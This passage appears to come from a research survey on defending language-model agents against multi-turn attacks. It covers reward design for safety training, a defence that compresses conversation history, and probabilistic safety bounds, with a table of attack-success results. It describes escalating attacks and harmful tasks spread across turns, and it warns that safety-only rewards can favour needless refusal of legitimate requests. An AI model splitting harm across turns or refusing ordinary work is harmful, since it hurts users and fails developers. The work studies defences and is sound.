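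Deciding which turns to penalise is harder when the harm is spread over several of them. The first release in the hospital example was legitimate, and penalising it could teach the agent to refuse ordinary requests. GRPO partly avoids this because its advantages add up to zero within a group, so if every attempt makes the first release in identical text, the updates to that text cancel. They don't cancel if some attempts refuse the first request. Those attempts are also safe, so a return based only on safety scores refusing immediately at least as high as refusing at the right moment. Training also needs legitimate conversations that begin the same way, with a reward for completing them.

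#### Making distributed harm visible before the action

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) add a small network that, before each action, compresses the trajectory so far into a signal and feeds it to the agent's language model, whose own weights stay fixed. For training examples, they state a harmful task openly and record the model's safe response. The network then learns to produce that response from the multi-turn version of the same task, where the goal is less obvious.

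The method trains the model on the point just before the final action and discards trajectories in which the harm has already happened. This teaches the model to stop once the goal becomes clear, without penalising every earlier harmless step. The training data also includes examples of benign behaviour to limit unnecessary refusals.

With training examples from one kind of tool, the method reduced the share of successful attacks to below 8% on three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. The strongest competing defence left it at about 20% to 34%. On eight kinds of tools not seen in training, the share stayed below 7%. These results support judging an action with its full history, but they come from a defence that changes how the model generates actions, and they don't compare returns for reinforcement learning.

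### How far a guarantee for one turn extends

If a developer can guarantee that each turn is safe with a certain probability, the guarantee for a whole conversation is weaker. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of remaining safe for one more turn, over all safe states and all messages the attacker may send. The probability that all $k$ turns are safe is then at least $p^k$. This probability equals the expected worst-turn return if safe turns score 1 and unsafe turns score 0. With $p = 0.95$, the bound stays above 90% for only two turns and falls to about 60% for ten turns and 8% for 50.

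Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to obtain better bounds. They divide conversations into *modes*, which are groups of similar dialogue states, and measure the chance of staying safe within a mode separately from the chance of staying safe when moving to another. If the modes don't overlap, each turn within a mode is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, and each of at most $m$ moves is safe with probability at least $q$, the bound becomes

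$$P(\text{all } k \text{ turns safe}) \ge (1-\delta)^{k-m}\, q^{m}$$

For 20 turns with three moves, $\delta = 0.02$ and $q = 0.7$, this gives 24%, compared with 12% from the simple bound with $p = 0.9$. The improvement depends on moves being rare, so an attacker who can frequently change the subject weakens it.

A second assumption, *safety persistence*, is that each turn has probability at least $\beta$ of staying safe and keeping a fixed share of its distance from failure. This gives a bound of $\beta^k$. By Liu and colleagues' definitions, $\beta$ can't be larger than $p$, because staying safe with some distance to spare is stricter than staying safe. Yet they present the bound as an improvement when $\beta$ is larger than $p$, and for one model they report $\beta = 0.79$ and $p = 0.78$. This is possible only because they estimate $\beta$ from sampled messages instead of the worst ones.

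Their main results combine both ideas. Multiplying out the combined formula gives the mode-based bound times a factor of $\beta$ for each move between modes, so the combined bound should never exceed the mode-based one. In the reported results it sometimes does, so the certified figures below are better read as estimates. The measured figures show the share of 100 conversations that stayed safe under a gradually escalating attack.

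| Model | Simple bound, 5 turns | Certified, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

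Even for these fairly old models, measured safety stayed above the certified figures. But the certificate covers only up to five character edits to a fixed message, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rephrases a request or spreads it over several turns. The theory defines safety on the whole dialogue, but the detector mainly checks for refusals and dangerous keywords, so it could miss harm that no single answer reveals.

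The ten-turn conversations use the same escalation as the five-turn ones, with harmless messages added before it. Measured safety still fell by 16 or 17 points for every model. The added messages may have made the models more compliant, as the unrelated tasks did in Li and colleagues' study, or the detector may have wrongly flagged some of the extra answers.

No better general bound exists without assumptions like these. Liu and colleagues prove this with a system in which every turn is safe with probability $p$, independently of everything before it. Such a system stays safe for $k$ turns with probability exactly $p^k$.

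*Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* (2026) presents a training method that relies on a different bound. The paper gives conditions under which suppressing harmful answers to single prompts also limits the risk over a whole conversation. One condition is that the training prompts cover the situations that arise later in the conversation. Failure to meet this condition may explain why single-turn training transferred so poorly in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The method also credits early words in a safe answer for signs of refusal later in that answer. In tests with five models and seven multi-turn attacks, it had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 1.23 points.
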